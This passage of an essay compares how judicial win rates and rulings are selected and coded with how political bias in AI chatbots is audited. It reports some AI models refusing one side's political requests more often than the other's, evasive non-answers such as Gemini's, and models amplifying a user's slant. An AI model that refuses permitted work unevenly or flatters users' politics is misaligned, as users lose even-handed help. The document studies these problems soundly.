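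This variety makes it hard to correct a win rate without knowing how the parties in that area of law behave. Gelbach (2016) calls Klerman and Lee's position "unduly optimistic", arguing that almost any win rate can arise even when both sides predict accurately. They disagree largely about what a researcher may assume. If two judges receive similar disputes and the parties settle in similar ways, a difference in win rates probably shows which judge is more favorable to plaintiffs, though it may understate the gap between them. If the disputes or the settlement habits differ, it may not show even that. One approach is to model the selection itself. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, by Joel Waldfogel, does this and estimates each judge's threshold from how often cases go to trial as well as how often plaintiffs win.

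### Courts that choose their own cases

The Supreme Court adds another filter by choosing which cases to hear. *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* (Kastellec and Lax, 2008) notes that over the twentieth century the Court reversed the lower court in about 60% of its cases, while the courts of appeals did so in about 30% of their published decisions. The difference is more likely to arise because the justices pick cases they want to reverse than because they like reversing more than other judges do.

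To find out how much harm such choices could do, Kastellec and Lax built an artificial court whose preferences they knew. They copied real appeals about police searches to make a universe of 12,610 cases. They then set how much weight the court gave to facts such as whether the police had a warrant or searched a home, and used these weights to draw a liberal or conservative outcome for each case. About a quarter of the outcomes were liberal.

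They drew 300 cases from this universe for the court to hear, choosing about 40% by a selection rule, such as "take close cases", and the rest at random. They then analysed the cases as a researcher would and compared the results with the truth. They repeated this 1,000 times for each rule.

When the court favoured close cases, regardless of which side won, it typically looked 11 points more liberal than it was. Close cases split about evenly, while the whole universe of cases was only 25% liberal, so a docket with 40% close cases comes out about 35% liberal. When the court picked close cases with liberal outcomes, the error was about 30 points.

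Predictions about the cases that the court did not hear were worse. Depending on the rule and the run, between 18% and 72% of them were wrong, while guessing "conservative" every time would have been wrong in 25%. Under one rule, the court chose cases whose facts pointed clearly one way but whose outcome went the other. Searching a home actually made a conservative ruling about 40 percentage points less likely, but the estimated effect under that rule was slightly positive. The least accurate estimates often had the smallest standard errors, which would have made a researcher more confident in them. Kastellec and Lax invented the selection rules, so these results illustrate how severe selection bias could be but don't measure its severity in practice.

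Johnson (2023), in *The Active Vices*, looked for the effect in the justices' actual behaviour by comparing the cases they choose to hear with the emergency applications, often called the shadow docket, that parties bring to them. Orders on these applications are usually unsigned, so he used the 56 statements that individual justices signed in the 2018 and 2019 terms. He counted signing as a vote for the statement and not signing as a vote against. He estimated each justice's ideal point, a position on a left–right scale, from these votes and from 75 divided decisions in argued cases.

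The justices fell in much the same order in both sets of votes, with a correlation of 0.95. But the distance between Chief Justice Roberts, the most centrist conservative, and Justice Kagan was 50% larger in the argued cases, and the distance between Roberts and Justice Breyer was 92% larger. Johnson found a similar pattern in the 2010 to 2014 terms. He expected the signed statements to come from unusually divisive applications, which would make his figures too low, if anything.

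His result is plausible, but two features of the method weaken it. First, a justice who privately agreed with a statement but did not sign it counts as an opponent. Second, the two scales were estimated separately, so a high correlation between them shows that they rank the justices similarly, but not that one unit of distance means the same on both. The evidence that case selection affects apparent polarisation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly doubles it.

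Johnson also stresses that the justices choose questions as well as cases. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 case on political spending, the group that brought the case had dropped its broad constitutional challenge, and the justices themselves asked for arguments on whether to overrule their precedents. Johnson finds that a 5–4 decision is more likely when the Court adds or removes questions. The wording of the question helped divide the justices.

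In *Bonus 48*, an issue of his newsletter on the Court, Vladeck (2023) complains that most analyses of the justices' votes don't account for how the justices select cases and questions. His example is a newspaper essay by Ethan Leib and Nora Donnelly, who examined 87 cases about the meaning of statutes and found the expected ideological split in only 10. Vladeck accepts their count but, because of this selection, not their general conclusion that the Court is less political than people think. Johnson's findings might actually support that conclusion, since a low number of splits is more impressive on a docket that exaggerates division. But Johnson's figures combine all kinds of cases, and the justices may choose statutory ones for different reasons.

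The justices' choice of cases need not serve their own side. Bonica, Chilton and Sen (2023), in *The “Odd Party Out” Theory of Certiorari*, studied 17,871 petitions for review filed between 2003 and 2015. A party was the odd one out if its opponent and the lower-court panel shared the opposite politics, as when a conservative faced a liberal before liberal judges. The Court granted 6.4% of petitions in which neither party was the odd one out. The chance of review was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher when the petitioner, who had lost in the lower court, was the odd one out, and liberals and conservatives benefited equally. There was no such increase when the winner was the odd one out.

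Bonica and colleagues interpret this as extra scrutiny of rulings that might have been biased. If they are right, such rulings make up a larger share of the Supreme Court's docket than of all appeals decisions. A researcher who used the docket to judge the courts of appeals would then overestimate their partiality, even though the justices had favoured neither side in choosing cases.

### Prompts that the auditor picks

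If Judges A and B were AI models, an auditor could give both the full range of cases, including those that would have settled, and measure the rates of 60% and 40%. Using the same fixed set of cases for every model removes the selection effect from comparisons between models, as long as the auditor chooses the prompts before seeing the answers.

The prompts in a test are not necessarily representative, and the choice of prompts can decide the result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on a Swiss questionnaire about political principles and on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but clustered around the centre on the referendums, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referendums. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, which looks more like a bias against change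 than a left-wing or right-wing position. An auditor who used only one of these tests would have confidently reported an incomplete result.

Auditors can limit their own discretion by taking a complete set of questions that someone else produced, such as every motion in a parliamentary period, or by building prompts from what people really ask. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) began with 1.77 million opening prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They filtered these for political content, grouped similar prompts and extracted 212 issues, such as AI regulation. They also made 3,916 templates by collecting requests for help with writing and replacing the topic of each with a blank, keeping even the spelling mistakes. Combining every template with every issue, in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, produced 2.49 million prompts.

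The results, from models of November 2024 that developers have since replaced, show why the range of issues matters. When asked to write about the ethics of abortion without being told to take a side, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral. When asked to write about gender-inclusive language or cutting carbon emissions, it was consistently favourable, although Americans disagree about both. Auditors who tested only the most famous disputes could have missed these clear leanings and concluded that the model was neutral.

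*IssueBench* has selection problems of its own. Röttger and colleagues could compare models with voters on only 20 of the 212 issues, those that matched questions on a website where volunteers give their political opinions. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20, but Röttger and colleagues say these issues may not represent American politics as a whole. The prompts are also realistic individually but not as a collection, because every issue appears equally often and with every template. Real users ask about some issues far more than others, and they would rarely request some of the formats, such as a rap.

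### What users ask, and which model they ask

An auditor can sample real traffic to learn how common each kind of request is. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 in three public collections. WildChat contains conversations from users who agreed to share their data in return for access to ChatGPT models. LMSYS-Chat comes mostly from a site where people compare models, and ShareChat contains conversations that users made public through a link. Zu had two AI models classify the users' messages and checked the models' labels against human coding of 3,000 messages.

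| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with political content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.8% |

Across the three collections, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% involved working on a document, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or an argument. In WildChat, 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting, a much smaller share than were about government services and policy.

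An auditor can use these shares to reweight the results, so that each type of prompt counts as much as it does in real use. Suppose a model favours one side by 20 points when users bring opinions and arguments, and by nothing otherwise. A test with half its prompts of that type would show an average lean of 10 points. Weighting by Zu's overall share of 9.4% gives about 2 points, and weighting by the 25.0% share in ShareChat gives 5. Each average is correct for some population of prompts, but an auditor should also report the 20 points, because users who bring an argument get the full lean however rare such requests are.

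Reweighting also assumes that the tested prompts of each type resemble the untested ones, and small sampling decisions can undermine this assumption. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) drew on 42,300 American conversations in WildChat and classified 1,493 of them, or 3.5%, as political. It then kept only the 1,019 with at most three turns, which makes the opening question easier to identify but removes nearly a third of the political conversations. Zu found that longer conversations in WildChat are more often about politics, with 2.6% of single-question exchanges being political compared with 12.4% of conversations with eleven or more user messages.

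The sampling date also affects which prompts get observed. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of American political conversations in which the user took a position jumped by 8.5 percentage points. Zu found no clear change outside the United States. A sample from the week before the call would have contained fewer conversations in which a model might flatter or resist a user's politics.

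Users also choose which model to ask, which is the closest parallel to Priest and Klein. People who expect a model to refuse or lecture them may go elsewhere or phrase the request more carefully. Suppose conservatives learn that a model responds badly to blunt questions about immigration, and those who keep using it start asking in neutral terms. The model's logs would then show satisfactory answers to both sides, much as the partial judge's record showed equal win rates. How often this happens is unknown, because public collections of prompts rarely reveal what someone decided not to ask. An auditor should therefore use real traffic to decide which topics and tasks to test, but write the mirrored version of each prompt. The auditor should give both versions to every model, because comparing two models on their own logs would bring back the problem that the common docket solved.

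### Refusals

A model can also remove cases from the record by refusing to answer. Many tests discard refusals because there is no text to score. Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 left-wing requests for help and 100 matching right-wing requests, and grades each answer as good or poor.

| | Left requests | Right requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 50 |
| Good answers | 70 | 40 |
| Poor answers | 30 | 10 |
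| Good answers as a share of those given | 70% | 80% |
| Good answers as a share of all requests | 70% | 40% |

The model seems to favour the right by 10 points when refusals are dropped, but it favours the left by 30 points when they count as no help. This could easily happen in practice if a model refuses the right's more contentious requests and answers only the easy ones, which it handles well.

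*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) documents the same error in tests for other kinds of bias. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused some groups' prompts more often than others', and tests that filtered out refusals before scoring could not detect this. The evidence concerns characteristics such as nationality rather than political party, and some refusals of prompts about North Korea may reflect concerns about sanctions. The paper therefore shows that the error occurs, but not how common it is in political audits.

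Discarding whole questions has a similar effect. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models' values with those of Europeans, left out of its main analysis any survey question that at least one model refused completely. One of these asked people to place themselves on a left–right scale. The rule ensures that all models are compared on the same questions, but one model's refusals can remove the most openly political question for all the others.

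Forcing the model to answer does not solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave substantively different answers when they had to pick an option than when they could write freely. Adding a middle option creates a different ambiguity, since in surveys of people a middle answer can mean a moderate view, indecision or reluctance to say.

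Auditors do better to count refusals as a separate outcome and report them for each side. Unequal refusal rates are not in themselves political partiality. In *IssueBench*, Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the time on 24 issues when asked to write positively and on only 4 when asked to write negatively, but the 212 issues include domestic violence and white supremacy, where declining to write in favour is reasonable. Kastellec and Lax suggest that court researchers study a random sample of the cases that the justices turned down. An auditor can likewise read a random sample of refused prompts with their mirrored versions and check whether the model answered a comparable request from the other side.

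Counting refusals as no help measures what users received. If an auditor instead wants to know how well the model would have written had it answered, the result is a range. In the example, the 50 missing answers could all have been poor or all have been good, so the right's share of good answers lies between 40% and 90%. The left's share is 70%, so the model could lean anywhere from 30 points to the left to 20 points to the right, and the auditor can't tell which side it favors. With 5 refusals instead of 50, the range would be only 5 points wide. If the model refuses requests from both sides, the width is the sum of the two refusal rates, so these bounds are most useful for models that seldom refuse.

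## Who decides what counts as a liberal or a neutral answer

The refusal example relied on the assumption that someone could sort a model's answers into good and poor ones. Researchers make a similar assumption when they count a judge's liberal votes. A judge votes to affirm or reverse a lower court, and someone else has to decide which political side the vote helped. Political scientists call this step outcome coding. Coders finish it before the statistical analysis begins, so readers of a study rarely see how many judgement calls it involved.

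### How a ruling gets its label

Many studies of the Supreme Court take their labels from the Supreme Court Database, which the political scientist Harold Spaeth created. A coder first assigns each case an issue, such as search and seizure. A rule for that issue then turns the outcome into liberal, conservative or "unspecifiable". The Supreme Court Database's *Decision Direction* page lists the rules, and these are some of them:

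| Issue | Liberal outcome |
|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | The accused wins |
| Civil rights | The person claiming the right wins |
| Business regulation | The government wins, or the business loses |
| Federal taxation | The government wins |
| Federalism | Federal power wins over the states |
| Disputes between states | Unspecifiable |

The rules mostly follow ordinary usage, with many exceptions. A union's win usually counts as liberal, for example, but in antitrust cases the liberal outcome is the one that favours competition, even if the union loses.

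A ruling can be labeled both liberal and conservative when the case fits two issues. In *Air Pollution Variance Board v. Western Alfalfa* (1974), a health inspector had checked a company's smoke by going onto its land without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The ruling is conservative as a search-and-seizure case, because the party claiming a constitutional right lost, but liberal as a natural-resources case, because it favored environmental protection. The Supreme Court Database gives both labels but lists search and seizure first, so a researcher who keeps only the first issue will count the ruling as conservative. For cases decided before 1946, the database has only the first issue.

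Another rule covers cases in which the majority and the dissent both help the same side. Suppose the majority orders a new trial for a convicted man and the dissenters would have thrown out his conviction entirely. Under the Supreme Court Database's *Decision Direction Dissent* rule, the majority's decision counts as conservative because it gave him less than the dissent would have, even though he won. This makes sense for comparing justices within the case but is misleading for counting how often the Court sides with defendants.

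Spaeth described coding cases within a few days of the decision, so he already knew who had won and how each justice had voted. That knowledge could influence which issue he chose when a case fit two. The political science site Good Authority gives the example of *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), about a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers would be liberal if the case were coded as a First Amendment case and conservative if it were coded as an antitrust case.

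Harvey and Woodruff (2013) tested for this problem in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*. In a sample of broadly comparable cases, they found that a case's issue label depended partly on who had won and on the Court's known leanings, in the direction that confirmed expectations of that Court. They concluded that the database overstates how much the justices' preferences affect decisions.

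In an invented example, a liberal Court and a conservative Court decide the same 100 cases in the same way. In 80 of the cases only one label fits, and 40 of these rulings are liberal and 40 conservative. The other 20 could take either label, and the coder picks whichever suits the Court's reputation. Although the two Courts ruled identically, the coder records 60 liberal rulings for the liberal Court and 40 for the conservative Court.

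There is still evidence of ideological voting despite biased labels, because relabeling a case reverses how every justice's vote in it is coded, so justices who disagreed still disagree. Biased labels can more easily distort comparisons between periods of the Court, because the labels determine which period looks more liberal. An earlier draft of the study, which Good Authority discussed, also found that biased labels had led researchers to miss evidence that Congress's preferences constrain the Court.

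### OpenAI grades its own models

In an AI audit, the grader does the coder's job. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For the southern border, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version is a complaint about "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and the charged conservative version is a claim that the country is being invaded.

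A second model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for just one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. When the models showed bias, they usually gave personal opinions, covered only one side or amplified the user's slant. They rarely refused to answer.

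Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. The models may be partial, and more willing to echo an angry liberal than an angry conservative, or the liberal prompts may have been angrier. Someone had to decide that the two border prompts were equally provocative, and a reader could reasonably disagree. An auditor could check by asking people from both parties to rate how charged each prompt is before any model answers it.

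OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, however. Zu found that about 3.3% of conversations in WildChat were political. If the same share of ChatGPT responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.3% of the political ones, which is still low but 30 times as high.

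The standard comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote the prompts, the grading rules and a set of reference answers meant to illustrate objectivity. Even those answers did not score zero, so a score of 0.107 is hard to interpret on its own. The test is more useful for comparing models by OpenAI's standard than for measuring how biased each one is.

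### Asking the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge whether AI models' answers were slanted and in which direction. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed respondents the answers in pairs without naming the models. Respondents could judge either answer in a pair as slanted. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

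*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in seven of the eight. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest.

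The models differed widely. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 had an average slant towards the Democrats of 0.17. Respondents saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and neutral on three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.02, and respondents saw it as leaning Democratic on six topics, Republican on three and neutral on 21.

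*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) warns that survey respondents may let their own beliefs distort their answers, or answer insincerely to send a partisan message. This could explain why Republicans saw more bias than Democrats did. It doesn't explain the Democrats' ratings well, because a Democrat who wanted to help the party would be unlikely to call the models biased in its favour. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence of the direction of the lean than of its size.

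In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Gemini was the only one without a noticeable left lean. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, leaned furthest left. Democrats still saw a left lean in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that respondents saw as unslanted.

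Those answers might just have been better written. But Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to be neutral, and people rated the resulting answers as less biased and higher quality. This is stronger evidence that people like neutrality, because the researchers changed the instruction themselves.

OpenAI told Fox Business that ChatGPT is meant to help people explore ideas, not to push viewpoints, and that users can customise it. The researchers replied that they had measured how the models look to users by default, not what the companies intended. That seems right, but the questions did not come from users with opposing views, so the study shows only a perceived lean in the models' answers, which is closer to position than to partiality.

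### The Washington Post's labels

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models by sorting their answers according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of answers with left-leaning arguments only:

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
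| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, built Arya on what it calls conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%.

The Post limited answers to 30 words, which makes the high figures less surprising. If a model has room for only one argument, the one it gives is evidence of its position. It is weak evidence of what users normally get, since few ask for an answer that short. Gemini fit both sides within the same limit, so the ranking may still reflect a real difference between models.

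The labels raise the same problem as *Western Alfalfa*. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A model that only argued against conquest counted as left-leaning, which makes sense only if conquest is the conservative position, and many conservatives would say it isn't. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model might have to misstate the facts to get credit for balance.

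Claude's 43% and the scores of around 95% that Anthropic reported for earlier Claude models measure different things. Anthropic tested whether Claude gave equally good help with opposite requests, while the Post looked at what a model says when nobody has asked for a particular side.

### Checking the grader

Hall calls the evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic serious and thoughtful, but objects that both companies used their own models as graders. If a model picked up a political lean in training, it may not recognise that lean in another model from the same family. He also reports that AI grades of political bias often differ from how Americans see the same text. Finally, he argues that the public is unlikely to trust a company that marks its own work, even if the marks are right. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes the competing Llama models, on matters he says are unrelated to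 this research.)

Neither company seems to have answered Hall directly. The closest thing to a reply is a check that Anthropic published with its evaluation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example because it said only that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which one answer was clearly more persuasive or better organised. Claude rated both kinds of pair as uneven.

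This partly answers the charge of favouritism. If Claude had been inflating its own family's scores, the largest disagreement should have been about Claude models. The graders seem to have applied the instructions differently, with Claude giving more weight to substance. Claude's interpretation seems to fit the definition in Anthropic's instructions better, since that definition covers depth and evidence. But part of Llama 4's low score then depends on how strictly the grader applies those instructions.

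Grading with a rival's model does not address Hall's other points. Claude and GPT-5 were trained on much of the same public text, so they could make the same errors, and their grades could match each other but differ from voters' judgments. Only a comparison with human ratings can check for that. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three AI judges with the average score of three people on 100 answers, using a scale from extreme left to extreme right. The correlation was 0.626, so the AI scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ones. The researchers chose answers of a type that was hard for the AI judges to score, and the people were volunteers from their own lab. So an AI grader can probably detect an average lean across many answers, but its score for a single answer deserves little confidence.

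A grader's errors can also run in an unexpected direction. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by political slant, and the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. An AI grader that made these errors would report too much left-wing bias and miss most far-right content. Anyone who assumes that a left-leaning grader will under-report left-wing bias could therefore adjust its scores in the wrong direction.

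*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used a more careful grading process. Its main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, graded no Anthropic models. A model from another developer regraded every pair of answers, and two people graded 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. Both AI graders also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, which made little difference. The two AI graders ranked the models consistently, and the main grader agreed reasonably well with the people.

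Hiding names is the obvious remedy for the problem that Harvey and Woodruff found, since coders who don't know which Court decided a case can't favour the label they expect from that Court. It works less well for domestic politics, because a grader will still know which of two essays on gun control argues for stricter laws after an auditor deletes "Democrat" and "Republican" from both.

### Rival standards of neutrality

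Better graders would still need a standard to grade against. The four tests reward different things, and a model could score perfectly on any one of them while failing in another way.

| Test | Who grades | What earns a perfect score | What a model could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | No sign of the five kinds of bias | Write better speeches for one party |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Equally good help with opposite requests | Volunteer one side's opinions elsewhere |
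| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Survey respondents | No slant that readers notice | Refuse to answer |
| Washington Post | The newspaper | Arguments from both sides | Always conclude in favour of the same side |

Anthropic's standard, *equal quality of help*, works for requests for a speech or an essay, where the user has already chosen a side. It is of little use when someone asks whether the death penalty should exist, because there is no opposite request to compare it with.

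One possible standard for such questions is the *median voter*, who has half the electorate on each side. The Decoder uses a similar standard when it notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, although Gallup has found for decades that most Americans support it. If 70% of voters hold one view, the median voter is one of them, so a model at the median would side with the majority, and the other 30% could fairly call it partial. The median also differs between countries and changes over time, so a model could become biased by this standard even if its answers stayed the same.

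*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why a neutral model can still change people's minds. Good arguments and new facts sometimes ought to persuade people, and a model trained to leave opinions unchanged would have to hide such facts, or even lie about them.

Stray proposes *maximum equal approval* instead. A neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side approve of, with the same level of approval on both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, make this precise. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of answer y to question x. First, discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

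y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

They tested the idea with 7,434 American participants and 20 issues, using questions that they adapted from Reddit posts. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. Five models gave their default answers. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Approval runs from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), and these are averages over all the issues:

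| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's default answer and the balanced answer show why the definition has two parts. Both have a gap of only 0.01, but each side liked the balanced answer better, so Grok's is not on the frontier. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have rated them equally neutral.

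The balanced answer came out as the neutral one on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did on more than 15%. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that took its own side. Abortion was an exception, where approval fell by 26% among conservatives. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

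These results are good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can often approve of the same answer to a question about it, but they don't show that approval is the right standard for every request. Suppose someone asks for a persuasive essay against abortion. If the standard is equal quality of help, the model should write it, and write an equally good essay for the other side when asked. A model held to equal approval might instead write a balanced answer both times, which would please the average reader more than the person who asked.

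### A question with an answer

Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. The reason for caution is easy to see with the question of whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. The evidence strongly favours yes, but many Americans doubt it. Suppose that a survey produced these approval scores, which are invented:

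| Answer | People who accept it | People who doubt it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Yes, and the evidence is very strong | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B: Yes, with a fair account of the doubts and of what remains uncertain | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| C: Scientists are evenly divided | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| D: No | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

All four answers are on the frontier, because any change that pleases one group more pleases the other less. Under equal approval, the best answer is C, which is false. *Accuracy* rules out C and D. Under the median-voter standard, the answer would depend on the latest poll, although the cause of the warming does not. Equal quality of help has the usual problem with mirrored requests when one side has better evidence. The same problems would arise on a question where the evidence favours a view more common on the right, for example that nuclear power causes far fewer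 deaths than coal per unit of electricity.

Stray and colleagues suggest that their standard may encourage accuracy anyway, because each side will punish an answer that misstates the facts at its expense. Suppose people who accept the evidence are annoyed by C and rate it only 0.40. C still has the smallest gap between the two sides, at 0.15. But if the auditor instead compares each answer's lower rating and picks the answer for which it is highest, B wins by 0.45 to 0.40. The choice between these two rules made little difference in the real study, but on factual questions it could decide whether the "neutral" answer is true.

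It seems safer to discard inaccurate answers first and then look for equal approval among the rest. In the example, that leaves A and B, and B is the better answer under either rule. Hall likewise wants models to lay out the main perspectives when a question depends on values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society. Such an answer might offend neither party, but it would still be discarded as inaccurate.

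Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and partisans will sometimes disagree about that too. Many questions also mix facts with values. An answer on carbon taxes, for example, may include claims about emissions and household costs. The auditor can check each claim, then ask both sides what they think of the whole answer.

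## How judges are placed on a left–right scale

A count of a judge's liberal votes depends on how coders labeled each vote and on which cases happened to come up. Political scientists therefore often prefer to estimate a judge's *ideal point*, or position on a left–right scale, from the judge's votes or other evidence.

### Measures that do not use votes

If a researcher calls a judge conservative because she casts conservative votes, using her conservatism to explain those votes is circular. Measures based on other evidence avoid this problem.

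The simplest measure of a judge's ideology is the party of the appointing president. It requires no judgement calls, as Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) point out in *Measuring Political Preferences*, but it treats all of a party's appointees as equally committed to the party's agenda. For the lower federal courts, researchers often use a refinement called common-space scores. Presidents tend to defer to senators of their own party over appointments in the senators' home states. A judge therefore gets the score of a home-state senator from the president's party if there was one, and the president's score otherwise.

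Segal-Cover scores, which Jeffrey Segal and Albert Cover introduced in 1989, come from newspaper editorials about Supreme Court nominees. Coders classify each paragraph as liberal, moderate or conservative, and the nominee gets a score from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal). The editorials appear before the nominee joins the Court, so later votes can't influence them. But editors write more about civil rights than about tax law, and the scores predict votes on civil rights better. The scores also stay fixed throughout a justice's career, and few newspapers publish editorials about lower-court nominees.

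Another method, by Bonica and Woodruff, places state supreme court justices on a scale using campaign finance records. *New Measurement Technologies* (Ho and Morse, 2017) describes it as very promising. It doesn't rely on judges' votes, and it works for judges whom newspapers ignore. However, Kang and Shepherd's findings on party money suggest that a donation score may mix ideology with party loyalty.

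*Measuring Judicial Ideology Using Law Clerk Hiring* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2017) instead scores federal judges by the politics of the law clerks they hire as assistants. Hiring does not depend on which cases reach the judge or on tactical voting, and the score can change as the judge hires new clerks. The method assumes that judges tend to hire people who share their views. If most good applicants lean the same way, the clerks' politics may reflect the applicant pool more than the judge's own views.

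### From votes to a scale

The standard way to estimate ideal points from votes is an *item response model*, which comes from educational testing. A test-taker's answers depend on ability and on the difficulty of the questions. Similarly, a judge's votes depend on the judge's ideal point and on the properties of the cases.

Suppose a case has two possible outcomes. On a line from left to right, the liberal outcome is at L and the conservative outcome is at C. A judge with ideal point θ (theta) prefers the closer outcome, and the value of an outcome falls with the square of its distance from θ. The judge also responds to things that the line leaves out, so each outcome's value includes a random term with a normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two random terms. The conservative outcome's advantage, in units of σ, is then

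[(θ − L)² − (θ − C)²] / σ = [2(C − L)θ − (C² − L²)] / σ

The θ² terms have cancelled, which leaves a straight line in θ. Writing β for 2(C − L)/σ and α for (C² − L²)/σ gives

P(conservative vote) = Φ(βθ − α)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below x. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers derive this formula for legislators in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (2004) and note that it applies equally to courts.

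β measures how sharply the case divides judges by ideology. α determines where it divides them. The chance of a conservative vote is 50% when βθ = α, so the *cut-point* is α/β, which is also the midpoint between the two outcomes. For a case with β = 1.5 and α = 0.3, the cut-point is 0.2, and the model predicts:

| Ideal point θ | βθ − α | Chance of a conservative vote |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.8 | 0.04 |
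| 0 | −0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 4.2 | more than 0.9999 |

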